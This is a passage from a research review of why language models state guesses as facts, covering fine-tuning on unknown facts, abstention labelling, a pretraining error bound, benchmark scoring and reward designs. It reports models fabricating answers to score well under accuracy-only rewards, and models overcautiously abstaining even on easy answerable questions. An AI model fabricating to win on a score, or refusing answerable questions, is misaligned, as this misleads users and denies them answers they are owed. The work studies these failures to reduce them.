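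These results support Schulman's explanation of fabrication more than his proposed solution. Reinforcement learning against correct answers didn't stop the guessing by itself, but supervised fine-tuning with well-placed labels did. In both cases the model learned a blind guess for unfamiliar questions, and the training signal on those questions determined what the guess was.

The same problem affects reward models. Kang and colleagues trained some to judge whether answers were true. These models tended to accept any unfamiliar answer if all the unfamiliar answers in their training data were true, and to reject unfamiliar answers if they were all false.

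This matters for longer texts such as biographies, where a reward model that accepts invented facts encourages more of them. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on texts by GPT-3.5, which had knowledge that Llama 2 lacked, and another on texts by Llama 2 itself. Llama 2 is usually wrong when it writes about something unfamiliar, so the second reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores. Training Llama 2 with this second model produced far fewer false facts than either SFT or training with the first, and at least as many true facts as SFT.

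### What new facts do to old ones

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning could teach PaLM 2-S, a Google model, the facts it was missing. They first asked the model each question with ten different sets of example questions, collecting 17 answers per set. If it never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown. They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

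The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned few of them and they had done little harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had dropped. A simple linear formula fits the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

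Here *k* and *u* are the known and unknown facts the model has learned so far, each as a share of the whole training set. Learning an unknown fact therefore lowered accuracy by about as much as learning a known one raised it. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on types of question that weren't in the training data, though by less. For example, training on where obscure places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company.

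Accuracy fell most when all the training facts were unknown. Overall accuracy fell from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes, and accuracy on facts that the model had always given correctly before fine-tuning fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

This differs from what Schulman described. A model that has learned to guess should guess when it doesn't know the answer, but this one got questions wrong that it used to get right. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that it learned to give answers without relying on what it knew. Another possibility is that the new facts interfered with the old ones. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) compared imitation, interference and limited capacity as explanations, and found that interference was a main cause. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a consistent finding that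 after a model learns new facts, the answers it learned become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

Other evidence is closer to Schulman's account. *PRISM* (2026) describes work by Ghosal and colleagues on facts that a model has stored only weakly. Fine-tuning on such facts can make the model pay less attention to the person or thing a question is about, so it gives a generic, plausible answer even when it has stored the right one. Gekhman's experiment is therefore strong evidence that unknown facts in the training data do harm, but weaker evidence that they do so by teaching the model to guess. The experiment also used only one model and trained it for 50 passes, more than most developers would use.

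Developers have nonetheless acted on the finding. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta matched the fine-tuning examples for Llama 3 to what the model had learned in pretraining. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) tested this idea on the newer models Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B by rewriting the example answers to fit what the models knew. This reduced hallucination in biographies and on a broader range of topics, with no clear loss of general ability. The most effective version used only claims that the model could consistently recall when tested.

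### Losing the words for "I don't know"

Fine-tuning can also make a model stop admitting ignorance. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant, on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions with answers. Afterwards, the model was much less likely to object to questions it should have declined, such as those with a false premise.

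Shi and colleagues then tested whether the fine-tuned model still distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions internally. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text), to tell the two kinds of question apart. The probes worked well on the fine-tuned model, and even probes trained on the original model worked on the fine-tuned one without changes. Fine-tuning had therefore left the distinction largely intact inside the model, although the model's answers no longer reflected it. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, cite this result and report similar evidence after reinforcement learning.

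The ability to abstain also came back quickly. After only 60 training steps on data that included "I don't know" answers, the model abstained far more often. Shi and colleagues could also restore much of the ability by returning selected parts of the network to their values before fine-tuning and then making small adjustments. The model's refusal rate was 14 percentage points higher for questions about nonexistent concepts than for answerable ones before this repair, and 36 points higher after it. Accuracy on HotpotQA hardly changed (30.65% before, 30.3% after).

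This fits the idea that SFT teaches a model how to answer and mostly doesn't change what it knows. It also suggests that fine-tuning can do two separate kinds of damage, since Gekhman's model lost right answers while Shi's lost the habit of abstaining. But questions about things that don't exist differ from questions whose answers the model doesn't know. A probe could detect an odd premise without being able to tell whether the model has learned an obscure chemist's birthday.

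### Relabelling the examples

The main objection to Goldberg's conclusion is that supervised fine-tuning can also teach abstention if the examples are labelled according to what the model knows. Kang and colleagues showed this with trivia questions, as did Gekhman and colleagues. In one of the Gekhman training sets, half the facts were unknown to the model, and the researchers changed the answers for those facts to "I don't know". After training on the relabelled set, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. When trained without relabelling, it answered every question and got 43.0% right. Relabelling therefore reduced wrong answers from 57% to about 22% of all questions, but also reduced right answers from 43% to about 36%. It also prevented the loss of accuracy from longer training.

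Researchers can get the labels by testing what the model knows. In *Alignment for Honesty* (2023), the model answers each question several times and the researchers calculate the share of correct answers. If the share is high enough, the training example uses one of the model's own correct answers. Otherwise it uses an apology for not knowing. R-Tuning, another widely used method, also starts by testing the model. As *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes it, each example gives the correct answer followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on whether the model had answered correctly.

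So the model produces answers, these are compared with the truth, and the result determines what the model learns. That is a form of outcome check, even though the last step is ordinary imitation. It also fits the definition of reinforcement learning in Goldberg's note, which includes any method that uses an external scoring function. The objection therefore refutes the claim that developers need a particular kind of algorithm, but not the claim that they need to test what the model knows. Kang's randomly labelled examples show the effect of skipping that test.

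Removing facts the model doesn't know from the training data prevents some of the harm, but it doesn't teach the model to abstain. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) points out that a model fine-tuned only on facts it already knows has no examples of "I don't know" to learn from.

The labels used in relabelling reflect what the model knew before fine-tuning, so they can become outdated as the model changes, whereas reinforcement learning keeps testing the current model. The labels are also crude, because it is unclear whether a model that gets a question right half the time knows the answer. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that models trained this way may abstain too much or keep hallucinating.

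Fine-tuning on relabelled data can make a model abstain too much. In Shi's results on the test with nonexistent concepts, it nearly doubled the model's score for identifying unanswerable questions, but the model also refused more answerable ones, and the gap between the two refusal rates shrank from 14 to 9 points. The gap grew on two of the other four tests. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* reduced needless abstentions compared with R-Tuning by weighting each example by how well the model knew the answer.

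Long answers are harder still. A biography may contain twenty facts of which the model knows twelve, and replacing the whole text with "I don't know" would discard those twelve. The text has to be rewritten to keep only what the model knows. *Stick to What You Know* does this automatically, but its testing procedure still takes too much computation for large training sets. Kang and colleagues chose reinforcement learning for biographies because the model writes its own text, which then only needs a score.

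### Before fine-tuning

Schulman explains how fine-tuning could make a pretrained model fabricate more, but not why the model would guess in the first place. Gao's equation applies to any imitated text, including the web pages used in pretraining. The people who wrote those pages also knew things that a model can't infer from the preceding words, and they too wrote without hedging. So pretraining could also teach a model to fabricate, contrary to one of Goldberg's readers, who argued that fine-tuning all of a model's weights is essentially more pretraining and so wouldn't teach it to lie.

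*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) studied small models trained from scratch to predict text, including one for classical Chinese. Their internal knowledge grew throughout training, and six of eight models came to distinguish real from invented history internally. But none learned to express uncertainty when it should have. On unfamiliar material, they used words of doubt only about 2% to 8% of the time at every stage of training. Counting such words is a crude measure, and larger models may behave differently. Still, these models were never trained to imitate annotators' answers, so the mismatch in fine-tuning can't be the only reason models state guesses as facts.

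## Rare facts and scores that reward guessing as the cause

If models state guesses as facts before any fine-tuning, part of the cause must lie in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues (preprint, September 2025; *Nature*, April 2026) argue that pretraining leads a model to make errors about facts that its training text rarely mentions. They say developers could train those errors away afterwards, but the tests used to compare models give a guess a better expected score than "I don't know".

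### Generating and classifying

Proving that pretraining leads to errors is harder than it sounds, because some language models never make any. Examples are a model that always writes "I don't know" and one that recites random documents from error-free training text. Both are very bad at predicting text, so the proof has to use the fact that pretraining pushes a model to match its training text.

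Kalai and colleagues do this by turning the model into a classifier. They divide all plausible texts into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. The classifier has to tell them apart in a mixture, half of it real text (which they assume is free of errors) and half of it errors picked evenly from *E*. It looks up the probability that the language model gives to a text. If this is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, the classifier accepts the text as valid, and otherwise it rejects it. Any language model can serve as a classifier in this way without further training. Their Theorem 1 links its two error rates:

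$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error, and err with the subscript "iiv" (for "is it valid") is the share of the mixture that the classifier gets wrong. The fraction |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures calibration in a weak sense, as the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and how often those texts occur in real writing.

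The 2 comes from comparing the model's probabilities with the mixture's. If the classifier accepts an error, the model gave that error a probability above 1/|*E*|, but the error makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the mixture. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's. If the classifier rejects valid texts that make up, say, 10% of real writing, those texts make up 5% of the mixture. A calibrated model also gives about 10% of its probability to texts below the threshold. Each valid text there has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so together they take up at most |*V*|/|*E*|, and the rest of the 10% goes to errors.

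Suppose the model has never seen the birthday of Anna Berg, the imaginary chemist, and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 possible errors and two valid answers, the true date and "I don't know". Each date has a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all, including the right one, and is wrong on half of the mixture. No text is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

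If the model always answers "I don't know" instead, it makes no errors. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the model then gives all its probability to an answer that never appears in the text about Berg, which makes δ equal to 1.

Pretraining keeps δ small. Suppose the texts above the threshold make up 70% of real writing but get only 60% of the model's probability. Raising all their probabilities by the same factor, and shrinking the rest so the total stays at 1, would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the size of the slope of the loss as that factor changes, so δ is zero once training reaches a point where small changes to the factor no longer lower the loss.

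The argument applies to any model that fits the distribution of its training text, whether or not it writes one token at a time. These errors can therefore occur without an earlier mistake or an annotator who knows more than the model.

### Facts that appear once

How often the classifier goes wrong depends on the subject, and the theorem doesn't specify it. Spelling, for example, follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't.

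Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how many such facts a model is missing. Suppose a sample of 1,000 mentions of birthdays includes 200 people who come up only once. By Turing's estimate, the next mention has a 20% chance of being about someone who isn't in the sample. If many people have come up only once, there are probably many others who haven't come up yet.

For facts that are random and unrelated to each other, this gives a second bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

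$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

*N* is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by *N*. Min |*E<sub>c</sub>*| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The corrections are large for small datasets. If δ is zero, the guaranteed error rate is only about 8% with a million examples and about 19% with a billion.

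The model may have memorised every birthday that appears only once in its training data. Those birthdays only help to estimate how many questions will be about people who don't appear there. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that memorises every answer in its training data and guesses evenly about the rest, and they prove that its error rate is hardly higher than the singleton rate. The estimate assumes that people ask about each birthday as often as the training text mentions it. Users who ask more about obscure people will see more errors. Country capitals all appear many times, so their singleton rate is near zero and the bound is uninformative.

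Neither cleaning the data nor adding abstentions to it would remove these errors. If half of the texts about little-known people list the birthday as unknown, a calibrated model also outputs "unknown" half of the time and guesses the other half. It abstains as often as the writers do, regardless of what it has learned. Kang and colleagues saw a similar result in fine-tuning when they assigned "I don't know" labels at random.

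This bound extends an earlier one from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which did not cover questions or abstentions. According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the link between hallucination, calibration and facts that appear once.

Invented references fit the bound less well. Academics publicise their work, so a paper's title usually appears on many web pages, yet models are known for making up references. Rarity therefore isn't the only source of fabrication. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Their first theorem covers this case, because a model that stores titles badly also classifies them badly.

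### The price of a wrong answer

After pretraining, developers can train a model to abstain where it would otherwise guess. Whether this improves its test scores depends on what a wrong answer costs. Let a right answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering beats abstaining when

$$p - (1-p)L > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L} = t$$

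This *t* is the correctness threshold. The penalty creates the same incentive as a reward of *t* for abstaining, because the two scales differ only in their zero point and unit size. The table shows how the penalty affects a model that is 60% sure of its answer.

| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Average score for answering at 60% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Answer |
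| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Exams such as earlier versions of the American SAT used such penalties, but tests of language models rarely do. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, in which a model's software fix either passes the tests or fails. The exception is WildBench, where another model grades replies from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with flaws such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" may therefore score lower than a fabrication.

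Scoring by accuracy alone can rank a model that guesses above one that makes far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the other 63.2%. Accuracy therefore ranks o4-mini first. If a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost one and declining scored zero, GPT-5-mini would rank first, with an average of −0.05 against −0.56 for o4-mini. A model that never answered would score 0, higher than both.

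When the researchers told both models always to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini moved slightly ahead of o4-mini on accuracy, 21.8% to 20.2%. It answered almost every question, and its error rate rose to 76.7%. When it was free to abstain, it had got about 43% of its answers right. The instruction led it to answer about another 62% of the test questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points, so roughly nine in ten of the extra answers were wrong. This means GPT-5-mini had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

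### Stating the penalty

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use, because a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for an elevator. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question, such as 75% of the credit for abstaining. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

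They tested whether this would change which models look best. In February 2026 they gave SimpleQA to four models, with and without a safeguard in which the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. In each table cell, the first number is the score without the safeguard and the second is the score with it.

| Model | No rule stated, no penalty | No rule stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
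|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

On an ordinary accuracy test (the first column of scores), the safeguard makes every model look worse, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to leave it out. With the rule stated, the safeguard helps every model whether or not there is a penalty. The safeguard is slightly different in the third column, though. The stated rule there is never to abstain, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead. The experiment shows that open rubrics would give developers a reason to adopt a safeguard, but not that they would lead to models that fabricate less.

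Stating the rule also exposed overconfidence. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. Kalai and colleagues report that abstention rose with the threshold in all but one case, but not by enough to avoid these negative scores.

Smaller models may hardly respond to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold, the opposite of what the rule requires. Even when Moon told the models how likely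 an answer was to be right, the threshold barely affected whether they gave it. A high abstention rate can therefore result from the prompt's wording rather than the threshold.

These results suggest that a model can have an incentive without being able to act on it. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes, a scoring rule doesn't ensure that a model knows its own chance of being right. Open rubrics also differ from normal use, where people rarely attach a confidence threshold to a question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstaining leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess".

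### The same flaw in a grounded reward

Grounding the reward in the truth isn't enough to discourage fabrication. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else trains the model on the same score that an accuracy benchmark uses. Even if the checker's reference is perfectly reliable, the penalty *L* for a wrong answer is still zero, so guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

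Under GRPO, training can therefore make an "I don't know" that scores 0 less likely but never more likely, and the size of the effect depends on the question. Suppose a model gives seven guesses and one "I don't know". If the question is Anna Berg's birthday, the chance that any guess is right is only about 2%, so training usually doesn't change how likely the model is to abstain. If each guess has a one-in-five chance of being right, at least one is right 79% of the time, and abstaining then becomes less likely. Most of the pressure against abstaining should therefore come from questions whose answers the model partly knows. A habit of guessing learned on those questions could spread to questions about which it knows nothing.

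Training a model on its own text may stop errors from compounding, but it doesn't change how guesses are scored. Goldberg's proposal also depends on the score for abstaining, as experiments by Kang and colleagues showed. Search tools don't remove the incentive to guess either, because a guess could still score points whenever the search finds nothing.

The flaw is in the scores rather than the checker, which can deduct points for any wrong answer it recognises. Training with such penalties is the obvious next step, but it isn't trivial. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier failed attempt to train one model to follow whatever confidence threshold the question states.

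### Calibration after pretraining

The theorem applies fully only to calibrated models, and a finished assistant need not be calibrated in the sense of δ. Kalai and colleagues also make this point and reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program never hallucinates if it answers only a fixed list of questions and calculator problems and says "I don't know" to everything else. They also reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

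Poor calibration in this sense can be desirable. A model that says "I don't know" about every stranger's birthday doesn't match its training text, in which people state birthdays, so δ is large. But if the model is right whenever it says it is sure, its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated. Developers who want an honest assistant have to give up calibration to the training text while keeping the model's stated confidence calibrated.

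The theorem therefore explains why a model guesses right after pretraining, but not why it still guesses after months of further training. The explanation for the continued guessing depends on the argument about scores, which has less evidence to support it.

### Do benchmarks cause the guessing?

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers in effect optimise benchmark scores whenever they choose data, designs and training methods. They point out that OpenAI and Google publish results on many of the benchmarks examined in the paper. This makes their explanation plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they didn't train two models toward differently scored benchmarks and compare how often each fabricated. They also say that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

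Developers can resist the pressure to favor models that guess. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained often and scored lower on SimpleQA than o4-mini. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. The pressure also doesn't seem to affect all models equally. The full-size GPT-5's scores imply that it declined only about 7% of the SimpleQA questions when no rule was stated.

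In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) observes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate them by experiment. Naboulsi tried to separate them with 900 questions about American case law, science and medicine, some with well-known sources, some with obscure ones and some with none. Across 12 versions of open models, fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training (the stages after pretraining) to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the pretrained ones.

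One would expect this if post-training rewarded answers that look well sourced. But Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, and it didn't. The models may simply have learned to follow instructions, and so to supply citations when asked. Naboulsi concludes that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could show that the reward is the cause.

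## The case that grounded rewards reduce fabrication

Several groups have run the kind of experiment that Naboulsi called for, changing the reward while training small open models. Fabrication fell sharply when the reward came from checking answers against the truth and "I don't know" scored higher than a wrong answer. But some of the models abstained on everything, left out true details or became overconfident.

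### One group of eight answers

Suppose a model answers a question eight times under GRPO. Two answers are right, five are wrong and one is "I don't know". Each answer's advantage depends on how the checker scores the three kinds of answer.

| Reward for right / wrong / "I don't know" | Group average | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Advantage of "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
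| 1 / −1 / 0 | −0.375 | +1.375 | −0.625 | +0.375 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, training discourages the honest abstention and each wrong answer equally. With a penalty of 1, it reinforces the abstention, though less than the right answers.

The penalty reinforces abstaining only when the model's wrong answers outnumber its right ones, which matches the correctness threshold of one half for a penalty of 1. If five answers had been right and two wrong, the group's average reward would have been +0.375 and the abstention's advantage −0.375, so training would have discouraged abstaining.

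But as Goldberg noted, training can't reinforce an abstention that the model never samples. If a model abstains once in 1,000 answers, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain an abstention. If all eight answers are wrong, they all score −1 and the model learns nothing. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, saw this happen with Llama 3.1 8B. They first trained it with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, until it no longer abstained. When they switched to a reward that favored abstaining on questions the model couldn't answer, it still never abstained and got 44.5% of the test questions wrong.

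### Penalising wrong answers

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with rewards of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The models were trained on factual questions from CRAG and tested on CRAG and three other question sets. Another language model compared each answer with a reference answer. The researchers ran the experiment with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. The table gives Llama's average results across the four sets in percent, with abstentions making up the rest.

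| Training | Wrong, no documents | Right, no documents | Wrong, with documents | Right, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1 | 32.1 | 54.1 | 37.7 |
| SFT on reference answers | 75.2 | 24.8 | 58.9 | 41.1 |
| R-Tuning (SFT with "I don't know" labels) | 33.5 | 19.9 | 48.8 | 40.1 |
| RL: right 1, anything else −1 | 63.3 | 36.7 | 47.7 | 52.2 |
| RL: right 1, abstaining 0, wrong −1 | 20.5 | 31.0 | 18.8 | 44.4 |

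Without documents, SFT on the reference answers led the model to give more wrong answers and fewer right ones, as Schulman and Goldberg would have predicted. The two-valued reward produced more right answers, but also more wrong ones, because the model stopped abstaining. The three-valued reward cut wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5% and lowered right answers by only about one percentage point. Both reward schemes used the same algorithm and the same kind of check, so the score for abstaining explains the difference in their results.

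The comparison with R-Tuning is more mixed. Without documents, Qwen2.5 gave slightly fewer wrong answers after R-Tuning than after training with the three-valued reward (11.3% against 12.9%). But R-Tuning cut right answers from 22.7% to 9.8%, while the reward cut them only to 18.6%. Supervised labels can therefore reduce wrong answers just as well as the reward, but with a greater loss of right answers.

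The difference was largest on a task unlike the training questions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the R-Tuned Llama abstained 91.3% of the time and got 2.4% right. The model trained with the three-valued reward abstained 2.7% of the time and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training. This model seems to have learned to abstain when it couldn't answer, while the R-Tuned model abstained on almost any question in an unfamiliar form. On a set of CRAG questions that almost none of the methods could answer, the model trained with the three-valued reward abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong on the rest. Models trained with SFT or the two-valued reward were wrong on nearly all of these questions.

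Wei and colleagues also tested a reward that took into account whether the model knew the answer. They had sampled 256 answers to each training question and marked the question as unknown if none was right. Rewarding the model for abstaining on those questions didn't reduce wrong answers further (18.9% with the extra reward, 18.8% without). They attribute this to the labels, which stayed fixed while the model's knowledge changed during training.

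The best reward for abstaining depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Wei and colleagues compared rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 on CRAG with documents. As the reward rose, wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then 15.8%, while right answers fell from 57.7% to 56.6% and then 50.5%. The researchers prefer a reward of 0, but their measure is right answers minus wrong ones, which is the same quantity that training with that reward maximizes. In medicine, the extra caution from a reward of 0.5 might be worth the loss of right answers.

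These figures all count every wrong answer as a hallucination, including answers that come from misreading a document or from facts the model had learned wrongly, so they measure fabrication only roughly. Still, the shift from wrong answers to abstentions on unanswerable questions is what we would expect if the model were guessing less.

### Abstaining too much

The same reward worked less well when Gao and colleagues used it to train the same two models on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google. Llama's wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 11.5%, but its right answers also fell, from 38.7% to 34.9%. After training, Qwen2.5 abstained on 83% of the questions, and its right answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%. When the researchers used small batches of 64, Llama was soon abstaining on every question. All the answers in a group then earned the same reward, so learning stopped.

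They trace the problem to groups that contain wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers. An abstention always has a positive advantage in such a group, and early in training these groups greatly outnumber those that contain both right answers and abstentions. The model therefore learns to abstain before it learns to recall more of what it knows.

Their remedy uses a new reward and trains in two stages. If any answer in a group is right, abstaining scores −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is right, abstaining scores 1. In the first stage, half the questions use this reward and half use a plain reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Under the plain reward, groups without a right answer have no effect on training. The second stage uses the new reward for every question. Afterward, Llama got 42.7% right and 16.7% wrong and abstained on the remaining 40.6%, which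 was more right answers and far fewer wrong ones than before training.

This reward discourages guessing less, because one lucky answer in a group makes abstaining as bad as being wrong. Qwen2.5 trained this way got 26.3% right and 24.2% wrong, compared with 11.9% and 5.1% under the three-valued reward. If right and wrong answers are weighted equally, the three-valued reward produces the better model, with a net score of 6.8 points against 2.1. Gao and colleagues rank the models the other way because their reliability measure penalises frequent abstention more heavily.

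Some models become silent even on questions they nearly always get right. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how this can happen. Let *a* be the probability that the model attempts an answer. Training changes the model's tendency to answer by an amount proportional to

$$a(1-a)$$

This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in 1,000 times. It also multiplies the effect of the penalty that developers use to keep a model close to its starting point. Once the model has nearly stopped answering, neither the reward nor that penalty can easily get it to answer more often again.

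The model answers even easy questions less often because it uses the same parameters for all questions. If answering loses points on average across the training set, answering less often raises the reward. The average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, so the training curve seems to show steady improvement while the model stops answering.

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard questions on which answering everything would lose points. They tracked 500 held-out questions that the model got right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability that it would attempt one of them fell from almost 1 to below 0.01, in all three runs. In a control experiment, they removed the reward signal from the hard training questions, and the probability stayed at almost 1. Training on the hard questions had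 therefore caused the model to stop answering easy ones. A 7B model stopped answering just as quickly in a single run and largely recovered after about 6,000 steps.

This test was deliberately unfavorable. The model had to choose between answering and refusing with its first token, and the researchers chose questions on which answering lost points on average. Such an average loss is necessary for the collapse but doesn't guarantee it. On CRAG without documents, the untrained Qwen2.5 7B was wrong on 48.1% of the questions and right on 30.6%, yet after training with the three-valued reward it still answered about a third of them. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments with grade-school maths, no run collapsed when an answer's expected reward at the start exceeded the reward for "I don't know".

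Standard GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can also change the penalty that the developer chose. Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is 9, so that the model should answer only if it is at least 90% sure. If the model abstains in seven of eight attempts and answers wrongly in the other, the division gives the wrong answer an advantage of −2.65, the same as with a penalty of 1. A single right answer alongside seven abstentions would get +2.65, so training favors answering whenever the chance of being right is above one half. Che and colleagues point out that *TruthRL* avoids this distortion because its penalty is already 1.

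Even with a small penalty for wrong answers, training can instead make a model abstain too often. *EchoSpec* (2026) trains models that search for evidence before answering. In one test, the penalty for a wrong answer was only 0.1, so a model should have answered if it had even a 10% chance of being right. Within 50 steps of standard GRPO, it was abstaining on 61% to 79% of the answerable questions. Subtracting the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation made the abstention rate change with the penalty as intended.

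Other researchers change what training maximises. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, first showed the problem in a maze, where a small network earned 1 for reaching the goal, 0.4 for retreating to a safe square and 0 for hitting a wall or running out of time. Under standard GRPO it soon always retreated. With a similar algorithm, a reward of 0.1 for retreating made it stop retreating, and every reward they tried from 0.3 upwards made it do nothing else. They therefore replaced the average reward with

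$$(1-c)\,\ln p_S \;+\; c\,\ln(1-p_E)$$

where $p_S$ is the probability of success, $p_E$ is the probability of an error, and *c* sets how much the model should avoid errors. The logarithm of a probability changes fastest when the probability is small. As success becomes rare, the pressure to succeed therefore becomes stronger instead of fading away.

Arora and colleagues used this objective to train small Qwen3 models on maths problems, with "I don't know" as the safe option. At the most cautious setting, errors on problems from the AIME, an American maths competition, fell from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the share of right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The model must have abstained on at least 73% of the problems, so errors fell mostly because it didn't answer problems it would have got wrong. Many of the errors it avoided were guesses. A model trained with ordinary rewards sometimes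 wrote in its reasoning that it was about to guess, and then gave the guess as its answer.

A single model learned five levels of caution from instructions ranging from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses. An earlier method, Reinforced Hesitation, trained a separate model for each penalty, according to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. Moon found that small models barely respond to a stated threshold, but the single model's result suggests that training can teach them to respond to a request for caution.

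Another option is to adjust the abstention reward during training. *CalibraRL* (2026) raises or lowers it for each question according to how many of the model's attempted answers in the group were right. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) also bases it on the model's estimated chance of success, and lowers it if the model abstains too often across a batch of questions.

### Paying only for wholly correct answers

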